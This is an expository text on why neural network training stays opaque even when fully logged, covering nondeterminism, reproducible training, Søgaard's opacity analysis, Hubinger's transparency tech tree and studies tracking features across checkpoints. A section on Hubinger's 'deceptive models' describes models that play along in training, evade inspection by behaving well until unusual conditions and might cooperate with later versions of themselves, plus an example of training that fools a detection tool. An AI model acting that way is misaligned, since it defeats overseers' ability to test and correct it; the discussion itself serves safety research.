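Differences in the last digit can grow during training until they change a model's predictions. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested this with a small image classifier that was right about 90% of the time. They trained 100 copies with the same initial weights and the same order of data, leaving the low-level software library as the only source of variation. On average, two copies classified 10.5% of the test images differently. When everything varied, including the initial weights, the figure was 10.7%.

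They then changed one weight by the smallest amount that the number format allows, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, the model's accuracy was 30.85% or 41.27%, depending on that one bit. By the end of training, the accuracies were almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%. When they repeated the experiment with many models, this change produced roughly as much variation as any other source.

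A test score thus hides most of the divergence. About 1,050 out of 10,000 images would get different labels from two copies, only because of how the hardware and its library carried out the sums. Both copies share the same algorithm, code and data, so describing these would not explain why one copy labelled an image differently from the other. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) similarly reports that models trained on different types of graphics processor can be equally accurate overall but make very different predictions.

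More recent work suggests that the sensitivity depends on when the disturbance occurs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network partway through training, changed one copy slightly, and trained both with identical data and no random variation. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the copies to different solutions, meaning that the loss rises along a straight line between their final weights. The effect faded quickly as training went on. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pre-training made some language models less stable.

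Summers and Dinneen had found a much slower decline, with almost as much variation when they introduced randomness after 50 of 500 passes. The results are compatible, since Summers and Dinneen's randomness continued to the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once. Most of this evidence comes from small networks, because nobody trains a hundred copies of a frontier language model to measure how much they differ.

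### What repetition costs

Developers can force the additions into a fixed order, but then some parts of the processor have to wait for others. In 2021, Summers and Dinneen reported that this slowed training by about 15% for their image classifier. Qiang and colleagues report a slowdown of up to 37.9% in language models, but only for the attention gradient, which is one operation in the run. They recovered part of the lost speed by rescheduling the work, which made the operation up to 1.28 times as fast. They add that the industry increasingly treats deterministic training as standard. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model trained this way on tens of thousands of processors in under 30 days. Its developers could re-run any step and get exactly the same training loss.

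Reinforcement learning also needs the software that generates the model's answers to round numbers the same way as the software that updates the weights. Otherwise, the update treats the answers as if a slightly different model had produced them. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that generating text repeatably at first reduced throughput by about 61.5%, that later engineering cut the loss to about 34%, and that one project has extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. It concludes that exact repetition depends on engineering and cost, and that no fundamental limit prevents it.

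Repeating a run on different hardware adds far more overhead. *Verde* (2025) measured an overhead of 300% on some machines when training a small language model, so training took four times as long. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, which makes the software for such runs, trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 48 graphics processors. Their system was about 5 times slower than ordinary optimised training, and 6.8 times slower on a single machine with eight processors. These comparisons favoured their system, which used faster 8-bit arithmetic while the ordinary training used 16-bit. When both used 16-bit arithmetic, their system was 12.2 times slower on a single machine. Partly because of the overhead, the team trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what a comparable Olmo model had received. Their model averaged 25.4 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for the Olmo model.

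### Repeating a run without understanding it

To make a run repeatable, developers have to record the data and their order, the random numbers, and the order of the additions, which is much of what run transparency requires. But a person can repeat a run from such a record without understanding it. Exact repetition isn't necessary for understanding, either. If the clinic fits a straight line to its patients' ages on two computers, the slopes may differ in the last digit, but everyone will still know why the line rises. Summers and Dinneen found that linear models stay close to their original course after a one-bit change, so the difference between the clinic's two lines should stay small.

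Donaghy and colleagues' model, Open-1B, is the reverse case. Anyone can independently check its training by recomputing any step on an ordinary computer and comparing the result with the published one, bit for bit. During development, however, the gradient in the first part of the network grew past 1,000 after about 2,000 steps, while the rest trained normally. An exact replay would only have reproduced the explosion, so the team found the cause by elimination. Changing the attention code, the order of the additions, the data sampler and the learning rate did not fix the problem, but replacing the 8-bit layers did.

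Those layers rounded each weight to one of a set of evenly spaced levels, and training adjusted both the spacing and the weights. The optimiser makes updates of similar size whether gradients are large or small, so a weak but steady gradient kept widening the spacing until the rounding error swamped the weights. The team had not foreseen this, and suggests that the published literature does not mention it because others use the method only for brief fine-tuning. The team fixed the problem by recalculating the spacing from the weights at every step.

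This explains one fault in the machinery, but not what the model learned. Donaghy and colleagues write that their audit does not remove biases but lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That is too strong. The auditor can be certain which 400 billion tokens went into the model and what arithmetic the computers performed on them. With enough help, she could replay all 80,957 steps and arrive at exactly the published weights. But if the model gives the wrong date for a battle, her copy will give the same wrong date, and she still will not know which documents or steps it came from.

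## Why training can stay opaque when it is fully recorded

Open-1B's auditor has a complete record but no explanation. AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, a talk on neural networks, starts from a similar puzzle about designers. They know everything that goes on inside a network, and usually its data and training algorithm, yet leading designers call their own systems opaque.

*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2023) looks for the source of this opacity and first defines two kinds. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot, on inspection, say why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when experts cannot, on inspection, say how in general its weights resulted from the training data. The definitions match two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. She could point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that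 the patient's symptoms are identical to those of earlier patients who had cancer.

### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard examines five properties that people have blamed for the opacity of deep networks. The networks are large and nonlinear. They are continuous, because they calculate with values that vary smoothly, and instrumental, which means that their weights have no defined meaning. They are also incremental, because they learn from small batches of data in some order.

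Søgaard starts with a small model that people consider transparent, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from a network would be a poor test, since another property might keep the network opaque. He uses decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. A decision tree is a series of if-then questions learned from data. A naive Bayes classifier records how often each feature occurs in each class, and combines these proportions as if the features were independent.

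| Property | What happens in a simple model | Enough for inference-opacity | Enough for training-opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A huge naive Bayes model is too much to take in, but each weight is still a simple proportion | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Small naive Bayes models already calculate with continuous probabilities | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | A small tree can contain a nonlinear rule that anyone can follow | No | No |
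| Instrumentality | A small tree stays clear when one question concerns a combined quantity, such as mass (volume times density) | No | No |
| Incrementality | The result may depend on the order of the examples | No | Yes, unless every order gives the same result |

Søgaard illustrates the point about size with a classifier for film reviews. If a review contains four positive words and two negative ones, we can say that the four outweigh the two. As reviews get longer, too many words matter for anyone to keep in mind, and this kind of explanation stops working, even though one could still go through a naive Bayes model weight by weight.

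To illustrate nonlinearity, Søgaard chains two simple rules. If a number is over 30, the first rule multiplies it by 3 and adds 4. If the result is over 15, the second multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. Otherwise, each rule leaves the number unchanged. The inputs 10, 20 and 40 then give 10, 83 and 499, and a patient reader can work out why. The same reader could not follow a chain of a thousand such rules, but Søgaard attributes this to the chain's size rather than to nonlinearity.

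Søgaard gives the same answer whenever someone objects that many nonlinear steps, or many meaningless variables, are harder to follow than one. He therefore attributes a great deal of opacity to size. His test can find a property that is enough for opacity by itself, but it cannot show that nonlinearity adds nothing to a model that is already large. Nyrup's point that the weights of a nonlinear network interact suggests that it adds a lot, since in a large linear model one can still study each weight separately. Søgaard accepts that this interdependence makes networks more complex, but answers that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties. He admits that he has no proof that size is the only source of opacity. The absence of small opaque models is some evidence that opacity requires size, but it does not show how much of a large network's opacity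 comes from the way its parts interact.

The test's starting point can also be disputed. Facchini and Termine object to judging opacity against linear or rule-based models that people assume to be transparent. This objection is more serious for inference-opacity, where Søgaard relies partly on what other researchers say about trees and naive Bayes, than for training-opacity, where we can check the assumption with a small calculation.

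### The order of three examples

Suppose a naive Bayes spam filter learns from 40 spam messages, of which 30 contain the word "free". Its weight for that word in spam is 30/40, or 0.75. Shuffling the messages doesn't change the weight. If we delete one of the 30 messages, the weight becomes 29/39, or about 0.744. Anyone who can divide can work out how the data produced this number.

A perceptron, one of the oldest neural networks, behaves differently. Take one with two weights, *w* = (*w*₁, *w*₂). For an input *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂) it calculates *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and predicts the label +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training starts at *w* = (0, 0). Whenever *y*(*w*·*x*) is not positive for an example with label *y*, the algorithm adds *y* times *x* to the weights. The training data are three points:

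- *a* = (1, 0), with label +1
- *b* = (1, 1), with label +1
- *d* = (−1, −1), with label −1

If the algorithm sees them in the order *a*, *b*, *d*, the first point gives *w*·*a* = 0, so the weights become (1, 0). The perceptron then classifies *b* and *d* correctly, so the weights don't change again. In the order *b*, *a*, *d*, the first point moves the weights to (1, 1), and the other two points don't change them. Each perceptron classifies all three training points correctly, so further passes through the data wouldn't change either one.

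The two perceptrons label a new point, (−1, 2), differently. With weights (1, 0) the result is −1, so the first perceptron predicts the label −1. With weights (1, 1) the result is −1 + 2 = 1, so the second predicts +1. Nothing in the three examples explains the difference. The second perceptron's boundary between the two labels is also closer to the training data, with the nearest point about 0.71 away, compared with 1 for the first.

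There are six possible orders. The two that begin with *a* end at (1, 0), and the other four end at (1, 1), because *b* and *d* make the same change when either comes first. A person who has the data and the final weights (1, 1), but not the order, cannot tell whether the weights came from *b* or from *d*. The model has only two weights, so this ambiguity is not caused by its size.

How a perceptron got its weights makes no difference to how easily we can understand its predictions. A perceptron whose starting weights happened to be (1, 1) would classify every point exactly as one trained to those weights does, without having seen any data. The same coincidence is possible for any network with random starting weights, and Søgaard uses this to argue that incremental learning cannot cause inference-opacity.

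Incremental learning does not always cause training-opacity either. Søgaard cites ID5R, an algorithm Paul Utgoff published in 1989, which builds a decision tree from one example at a time but is guaranteed to produce the same tree whatever order the examples come in. Similarly, we can explain the clinic's straight line from the records alone, regardless of their order. Deep networks have no such guarantee, because their training can end in many different solutions.

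A footnote in Søgaard's article raises a problem for his claim that each kind of opacity stems from only one of the five properties. The footnote calls *k*-means, a method for sorting points into groups, training-opaque because its result depends on where it starts. The method chooses starting centres at random, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. If the points are 0, 1 and 2 and the centres start at 0 and 1, the groups are {0} and {1, 2}. If the centres start at 1 and 2, the groups are {0, 1} and {2}. But the standard version of *k*-means uses all the data at every step, so it is not incremental, and Søgaard's claim cannot be quite right. Training is opaque when the result depends on anything besides the contents of the dataset, such as the order of the examples or a random start. The training of a deep network usually involves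 both.

### What a log can explain

According to Søgaard, even a tiny network stays training-opaque because it learns from random sequences of data, and developers either don't store the order or delete it after training. Developers can change this by keeping a record of the order, as Donaghy and colleagues did for Open-1B. The argument also fits badly with Søgaard's stated scope. He says he addresses only opacity of the algorithm, not of the run, but in Creel's terms the order of the data belongs to the run.

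For the three-example perceptron, a log removes the opacity completely. It would show that *a* changed the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and that *b* and *d* changed nothing, which is all there is to know about how these weights came about. Without the log, the training lacked what Nyrup calls explicitness, because nobody had information about the order that they could have shared or withheld.

Now suppose the same perceptron learns from a million examples and makes 40,000 mistakes. Its final weights are the sum of 40,000 additions. A log can list every addition, and an expert could check any of them. But whether an example led to an addition depended on the weights at that moment, and therefore on the earlier additions. If she wants to know why the first weight ended at 212 rather than 180, she has 40,000 numbers that add up to 212. She can trace these additions one by one without finding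 an explanation she could give anyone else.

A log also leaves out what would have happened otherwise. In the order *b*, *d*, *a*, only *b* changes the perceptron's weights, so a log would correctly show *b* as their cause. Yet if we delete *b*, then *d* comes first and makes the same change, and the final model is identical. To discover this we have to train again without *b*. That takes a few seconds here, but for a language model it could mean another run costing millions of dollars. (Researchers have methods for estimating an example's influence without a new run, which Søgaard considers generally unreliable.)

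A log is therefore enough to make a short training run understandable. For a long run, a log shows what happened, but the run stays opaque because it has so many steps and each depends on the ones before it. This opacity is more like inference-opacity than Søgaard's table of separate causes suggests, because in both cases there are more interacting parts than people can survey.

Søgaard seems to recognise part of this. He compares asking how an incremental algorithm arrived at a model to asking how someone became the person they are now. An answer would require a complete recording of the person's past, and then a summary of that recording.

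### The size of a complete history

Søgaard estimates that a summary of training a network with *n* weights on *m* batches of data has to cover at least *m* × *n*² interactions, which he explains as the number of updates to *n* weights. The formula does not match this explanation, because each batch updates each weight at most once and *m* batches therefore make at most *m* × *n* updates.

The gradient for one weight can depend on the current values of all the others, so a single step involves up to *n*² such dependencies. Søgaard may have meant these, as the word "interactions" suggests. The two counts differ enormously for real models.

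| Model | Weights (*n*) | Steps (*m*) | Weight changes (*m* × *n*) | Dependencies (*m* × *n*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-example perceptron | 2 | 3 | At most 6 | At most 12 |
| A network with a million weights | 1 million | 1 million | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |
| Open-1B | 1.61 billion | 80,957 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| Olmo 3 7B, pre-training | 7 billion | About 1.4 million | 9.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |

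Søgaard assumes that *m* and *n* have six to eight digits in practice. That holds for many networks but not for current language models. The number of weights in the smaller Olmo 3 model has ten digits. At two bytes per number, recording all of its weight changes in pre-training would take about 20 petabytes, or roughly a thousand 20-terabyte hard drives, which is expensive but possible. A record of every dependency would need seven billion times as much space.

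If a training run is exactly repeatable, developers do not have to store every weight at every step, because they can recompute any of them from whatever they need to repeat the run. A complete history can therefore be quite compact, even if it covers ten thousand trillion changes. The large numbers are an obstacle only for someone who has to make sense of the history, and whether the right formula has *n* or *n*² makes little difference to that person.

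Søgaard suggests avoiding the stepwise history by predicting the final model from a few characteristics of the dataset. With *d* characteristics and *n* weights, the number of relationships falls to *d* × *n*. That is still 350 billion for 50 characteristics and 7 billion weights, and he concedes that the model itself may be too large for such a summary to make it transparent. A shorter summary would predict only some property of the model, such as its performance, and might lose much of the information.

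The Olmo team's formula for predicting test results from the data mixture comes close to this. A developer can use such a formula to decide how much code to add to the training data to improve a programming score. But it doesn't show how training on the extra code raises the score, and it doesn't help with behaviour that none of the tests measured.

### What experts may use on inspection

Søgaard's definition depends on what experts can say "upon inspection", but he does not specify what they may inspect or with which tools. If they may see only the finished model, even the spam filter fails the definition, because a weight of 0.75 could come from 30 messages out of 40 or from 3 out of 4. If they may see the data but must work by hand, the filter fails once it learns from a billion messages, because nobody can count that many. Yet Søgaard treats very large naive Bayes models as training-transparent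 because each weight is easy to compute, so he must be assuming that experts can use a computer.

With a computer, however, experts can also replay the training of a network and compute the exact value of any weight. If that were enough, Open-1B would be training-transparent. The spam filter differs because experts can also describe the weight as the share of spam messages containing "free". This description is true for 40 messages and for a billion, and it implies what would happen if someone removed a message. Nobody can give a comparable description of a typical weight in a language model.

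A sensible reading of the definition would let experts use any record and any program, but require an explanation that people can understand and that also covers what training on other data or in another order would have produced. This standard is demanding but possible to meet. The spam filter meets it at any size, at least for one weight at a time, and so does the clinic's straight line.

The words "in general" make Søgaard's definition stricter than most people need. A developer who wants to repair a model rarely has to know where all its weights came from. The Open-1B team understood its exploding gradient well enough to fix it, even though the model remained training-opaque by Søgaard's definition. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) offers a definition that fits such cases better: a system, or an aspect of one, is opaque if some barrier prevents knowledge or understanding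 of it, and that barrier can depend partly on who is trying to understand. By this definition, one aspect of a training run can be clear to its engineers while the rest stays opaque to everyone.

Søgaard also argues that opacity matters in practice only where there is a transparent alternative, and that the alternative to a network is often a person. He imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all had bushy eyebrows. When a new patient with bushy eyebrows reports trouble breathing at night, she diagnoses sleep apnoea. She may not know that the eyebrows influenced her, and no one can recover the sequence of patients that formed her habits. Developers could have recorded the sequence of examples that trained a network, so Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than people.

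He is right that the doctor's history is harder to obtain. But the comparison is mainly about access, and the million-example perceptron shows that an accessible history may explain little. The comparison is also irrelevant to a choice between two programs. A clinic that could use either a deep network or a straight line has a transparent alternative, and would have to decide whether the network's extra accuracy is worth the loss of transparency.

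### Knowing how a network changes and what it has learned

Søgaard loosely relates his two kinds of opacity to an earlier distinction by the philosopher Florian Boge. How-opacity concerns how a network automatically changes its function in response to data. What-opacity concerns what the network has learned, and Boge holds that it does not reduce to how-opacity.

The perceptron shows the difference between how-opacity and training-opacity. After a mistake, it adds the label times the input to its weights. This rule is simple however many examples the perceptron sees, so there is little how-opacity. But there can still be training-opacity, because without a log we cannot say which examples produced the weights, and after a million examples a log is not much help. An expert can therefore understand a learning rule perfectly and still be unable to explain its result in a particular case.

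Someone can understand both the training rule and the training history and still not know what a network has learned. The developers of the skin lesion classifier could have known its loss function, followed its weights through training and still missed that it was responding to rulers. In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim applies Boge's distinction to current methods for explaining models, and argues that many of them address how visible the computation is but leave the learned structure largely unresolved. Boge considers what-opacity unique to deep networks. Søgaard doubts this because people also attribute inference-opacity to other learning methods, so if Boge is right, what-opacity and inference-opacity must differ in some subtle way.

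Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, looks beyond a single training run to update opacity, the difficulty users of a medical model have in understanding how an update has changed it. He thinks existing solutions to the black box problem are largely ill-equipped to address this. More direct remedies, such as reports revised as the model changes or updates designed to be compatible with earlier versions, have risks or significant limitations in his view. A doctor using an updated model needs to know how it differs from the previous version, which she could not read off from complete training logs for both.

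Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, accepts that some machine learning is opaque in Humphreys's sense, meaning that someone does not know all the relevant elements of the process, and that this explains part of the problem. He adds that another part is researchers' lack of informative higher-level descriptions of their models. A training log can supply every missing element and still contain no such description, just as a list of every move in a chess game doesn't describe the players' strategies.

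One candidate for a higher-level description is a statistical theory of training. The forum post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* summarises a textbook by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin that develops such a theory, and claims that the theory has significantly improved our understanding of how networks work. Physics gives some reason for optimism, since a physicist can explain the pressure of a gas without following its atoms. But she cannot use the pressure to work out where one atom has been. Similarly, a theory that explains why networks of a certain shape train well may not explain why one of them gives the wrong date for a battle. That would require a description more specific than a theory of all networks and far shorter than a list of every weight change, such as an account of when the model began to associate the battle with that date and what it was learning from at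 the time.

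## Understanding how features and abilities form during training

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Evan Hubinger (2022) defines training process transparency as understanding what happens during training, such as when and why particular features of a model emerge. A feature is something the model represents internally, such as whether a noun is plural. This kind of understanding would explain, for example, how a model came to give the wrong date for a battle. Hubinger, who works on AI safety, worries that developers who can't see how training changes a model's internal structure would have to get that structure right on the first try, and he is very sceptical that anyone could.

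A researcher who inspects the finished skin lesion classifier might find a part of the network that responds to rulers, an example of what Hubinger calls inspection transparency. To understand the training as well, she would have to find out when and why that response appeared. If she learned that it appeared after, say, 2,000 steps, because most of the malignant photographs contained a ruler, she would know which photographs to replace.

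Developers can also reward a model during training for being easy to inspect, which Hubinger calls training-enforced transparency. This changes the model itself, so it differs from training process transparency, which is knowledge of how training produced the model.

He uses another term, robust-to-training transparency, for tools that stay accurate even when developers train a model on the tools' output. A small example shows how a tool can fail this test. Suppose the classifier's response to a ruler is the sum of two weights, *w*₁ + *w*₂, and the training photographs reward a response of 2. Training has reached *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 0. The developers have a tool for detecting the response, but it measures only *w*₁. They add its reading to the loss as a penalty:

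loss = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)² + *w*₁²

Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate now moves the weights towards *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 2, where the loss is zero. The tool no longer detects any response to rulers, but the classifier responds to them as strongly as before. In 2022, Hubinger wrote that there had been essentially no progress on robust tools. He expected that building them would require understanding training, because someone who knows why gradient descent changed a weight can tell whether the change improved the model or exploited a flaw in the tool. In this example, that person would see *w*₂ rise as *w*₁ fell.

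### One component or the whole model

Hubinger also distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means understanding one chosen piece of a model. Worst-case transparency means answering a question about the entire model, such as whether any part of it responds to rulers.

The second question is much harder to settle when the answer is no. If researchers understand 990 of a network's 1,000 parts, they may still not know whether one of the other ten responds to rulers. Even understanding all 1,000 separately might not be enough, since the response could come from interactions between parts.

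*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger's account of the interpretability researcher's ideas, describes a game that tests for this. One researcher secretly modifies a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another has to find the modification using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The second researcher can't choose a part that is easy to explain, because the change could be anywhere.

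Hubinger combines the two distinctions to arrange the problems into eight levels. The harder levels depend on easier ones, although he expects researchers to solve parts of several levels at once.

| | One component | Whole model, if it is not deceptive | Whole model, even if it is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a trained model | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 7 |
| Understanding its training | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
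| Tools that survive training on their output | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 8 |

Level 7 appears twice because he thinks that inspecting a deceptive model and understanding its training are about equally hard.

### Deceptive models

Hubinger uses "deceptive model" to mean a model that understands the training process well enough to act on that understanding, and that looks well-behaved because it is playing along. The ability to produce lies is not enough to make a model deceptive in this sense. Such a model might misbehave only in situations that testers can't easily simulate, so good test results would be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

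Inspecting the finished model might not help either. Hubinger suspects that a deceptive model could evade inspection in simple ways, without knowing which tools researchers will use. It might, for instance, commit to behaving well until something very strange happens, which would leave little for a tool to detect before then. He compares this to a person who learns to fool a lie detector by reasoning about how it works.

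For this reason he ties detecting deception to understanding training. If researchers understood the training process well enough, they might see the planning for evasion develop before it could succeed. This argument is more convincing if deception develops slowly, because ordinary tools would work on checkpoints from before the model could evade them. If the ability to evade inspection appeared between two consecutive checkpoints, the earlier ones would give little warning.

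Hubinger also points out a circularity. Tools that work only on non-deceptive models are safe to rely on only if the model isn't deceptive, which those tools cannot establish. He suggests looking for something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, and using level 6 tools to prevent that prerequisite from developing. This works only if deception does require it, and he concedes that even a short planning horizon would not rule out deception, because a model might cooperate with later versions of itself.

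One of several objections in the comments under the post was that even if following the training would solve the problem of deceptive models, other methods might too, so inspecting such models deserved a separate level. This seems right. Hubinger offered the claim only as a suspicion, and his reasons for it show that inspection is hard, but not that it must fail.

Another commenter doubted the tree's dependencies. The commenter expected that understanding training would not particularly help in building robust tools, and that understanding single parts would do little to solve the hard problems of the whole model. The commenter thought it would be better to start with a way to find chunks of a network that interact with the rest only through a limited channel, so that researchers could rule out all other interactions. Hubinger replied, without defending the dependencies, that he would be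 very happy if the post provoked such disagreement, and he encouraged others to draw their own trees.

Another commenter argued that researchers could probably reach quite high levels of the tree for small image classifiers, but that nobody knows how much of that would carry over to language models or whatever replaces them. Hubinger agreed with a suggestion that it would be enough to prevent deception, without being able to train it away afterwards, so level 6 should be enough and level 8 is more than developers need.

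### Induction heads and grokking

When Hubinger wrote the post, his most prominent example of training process transparency was the discovery of how induction heads form. Most language models are transformers, networks in which units called attention heads let the model use information from earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. An induction head completes patterns of the form "A B … A" with "B". If a text mentions Marie Curie and "Marie" appears again later, the head makes "Curie" more probable as the next word.

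Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly. They compared snapshots of many models from different points in training and measured how much better each snapshot predicted tokens late in a text than early ones. This advantage grew sharply in the same short period in which the induction heads appeared, and the loss curve has a bump there. In large models, this period comes roughly 1–2% of the way through training, according to *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

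Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture of some small models to make induction heads easier to form, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match when the heads formed. This is good evidence that the heads cause much of the improvement in those models, but weaker evidence about why gradient descent finds the heads when it does.

A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. They used a small network that learned to do clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms. Because they had worked out how the finished network calculates, they could measure how much it was already using that method at earlier points in training. They did this by removing either the components the method needs or all the others, then recalculating the loss.

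These progress measures changed gradually, well before the network's answers to new examples improved, so the apparently sudden ability had been developing for a long time. Nanda and colleagues attributed the final jump to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that shrinks the weights, because it slowly removed the memorised answers once the general method could replace them. This partly explains why the ability appeared, as well as when. But the researchers could design the measures only because they already knew the finished method, and nobody knows the finished method for a large language model.

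### Following features across checkpoints

Recent studies therefore use an algorithm to search for the features. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features from examples and describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few of them. But the dictionary for one checkpoint is of limited use for another, because feature 17 in the first may have nothing to do with feature 17 in the second.

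A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. For each input, a feature has a single strength shared by all the checkpoints, but a separate effect on each checkpoint's reconstruction. If this effect is close to zero for the first checkpoint and large for the second, the feature probably formed between them. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* had already mentioned work on comparing models concept by concept, and Hubinger suggested there that it could track how a model evolves during training.

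In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied the method to three language models with about a billion weights each, to study how the models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. For one of them, Pythia-1B, they compared checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, because the model's accuracy or internal activity had shifted around those points. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, accuracy on the agreement tests rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90%.

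The crosscoder learned 16,384 features from the activity of the model's middle layer on 400 million tokens. To find which features mattered for agreement, the researchers estimated how setting each one to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. Suppose removing a feature would weaken this preference by 0.1 at the first checkpoint, 0.3 at the second and 0.6 at the third. The feature's relative effect at each checkpoint is its share of the total, and because the total here is 1, the relative effects are also 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Some of the features they found in Pythia-1B are below.

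| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on features for particular words and fragments. Features for grammatical groups became important later, and some gained importance after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had stopped rising, so a test score would not have shown this change. The shares show when a feature mattered most, not how much it mattered, so the preposition feature's share of 0.99 does not mean it was more important than the others.

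In the multilingual model BLOOM, Bayazit and colleagues found that many early features belonged to one language, with punctuation features the main exceptions. By the end of training, after 341 billion tokens, the languages shared many more of their most important features for agreement, especially the languages written in Latin script, although English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared slightly fewer at 55 billion tokens than at 6 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer throughout, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation or brackets.

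Other studies also find that features form in an order. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders across pre-training and found that most features begin to form around one point, while more complex ones emerge later. They relate this to an earlier theory that transformers learn statistical regularities before they learn features. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders and report that features for specific subjects emerge at clear thresholds in both training time and model size.

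These findings are mainly about when features form. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints from finished runs and did not test whether changing the data would delay a feature or prevent it from forming. People also had to label the features by reading the texts that activated them most, which the researchers admit is somewhat subjective. The researchers estimated each feature's effect from gradients instead of removing the feature, so the estimates do not strictly establish causes.

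### Learning something before expressing it

A model can learn a distinction before its output shows it. In the last step of a prediction, a language model multiplies a list of numbers, called the hidden state, by a table of weights with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives a score for each token. He and colleagues call this table the readout and point out that training has to adjust it too.

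Suppose the hidden state is a single number *h* and the token "are" has a single readout weight *w*, so the token's score is *h* × *w*. Between two checkpoints, *h* rises from 2 to 3 and *w* from 0.5 to 1, which raises the score from 1 to 3. Changing only *h* would have raised the score by 0.5, and changing only *w* would have raised it by 1. The remaining 0.5 comes from the two changing together. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell how much of the rise is due to the readout.

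To separate the two, He and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label directly from the hidden state. They used it on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a larger relative of Pythia-1B. By step 512, the probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural. At the same step, the model's choice between the singular and plural verb was still at chance, so the readout was not yet using the information in the hidden state.

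In three Pythia models, the readout matrix changed most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. During roughly the same period, its rows for words in the same broad category, such as animals, became similar enough for a probe to identify the category. In OLMo-2-7B, which was trained differently, change in the readout also peaked at a similar stage, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

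This complicates the dates that Bayazit and colleagues give for Pythia-1B. Their checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens are about 0.35% and 1.4% of the way through training, so the main reorganisation of the readout happened between them. They measured a feature's importance by its effect on the model's output, which passes through the readout at that checkpoint. A feature that seems unimportant at 1 billion tokens may therefore already have existed in a model whose readout could not yet use it.

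He and his colleagues then tested a cause, which nobody can do by comparing checkpoints from a single run. They trained three small models with 31 million weights each, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, and varied only the learning rate of the readout. The typical readout feature peaked at step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 at the normal rate, and step 32 at four times the normal rate. A higher rate also let the model express sooner what its hidden states contained.

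The researchers then halved the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, and the peak did not move. This makes it more likely that the readout's learning rate sets the timing, at least in these models. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 lower than the normal model's, but by the end of training all the losses were within 0.06 of each other. A developer who compared the settings early would therefore have overestimated the lasting benefit of the fast readout.

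The evidence for the cause is still limited. He and colleagues trained each model only once. The readout also holds about 42% of the weights in their small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, and changing it may matter less in models where it holds a smaller share.

### Developmental interpretability

Whereas crosscoders give researchers thousands of features to interpret, a line of research called developmental interpretability starts from a single number, the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex a model is at its current weights. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe learning in models where many different weights can produce the same function.

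This approach measures how freely the weights can move before the loss rises. For example, suppose a model has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. If its loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the loss stays below a small number ε inside a disc with an area of π × ε. If the loss is only *w*₁², the second weight doesn't affect it. When both weights are restricted to values between −1 and 1, this loss stays below ε in a strip with an area of 4 × √ε.

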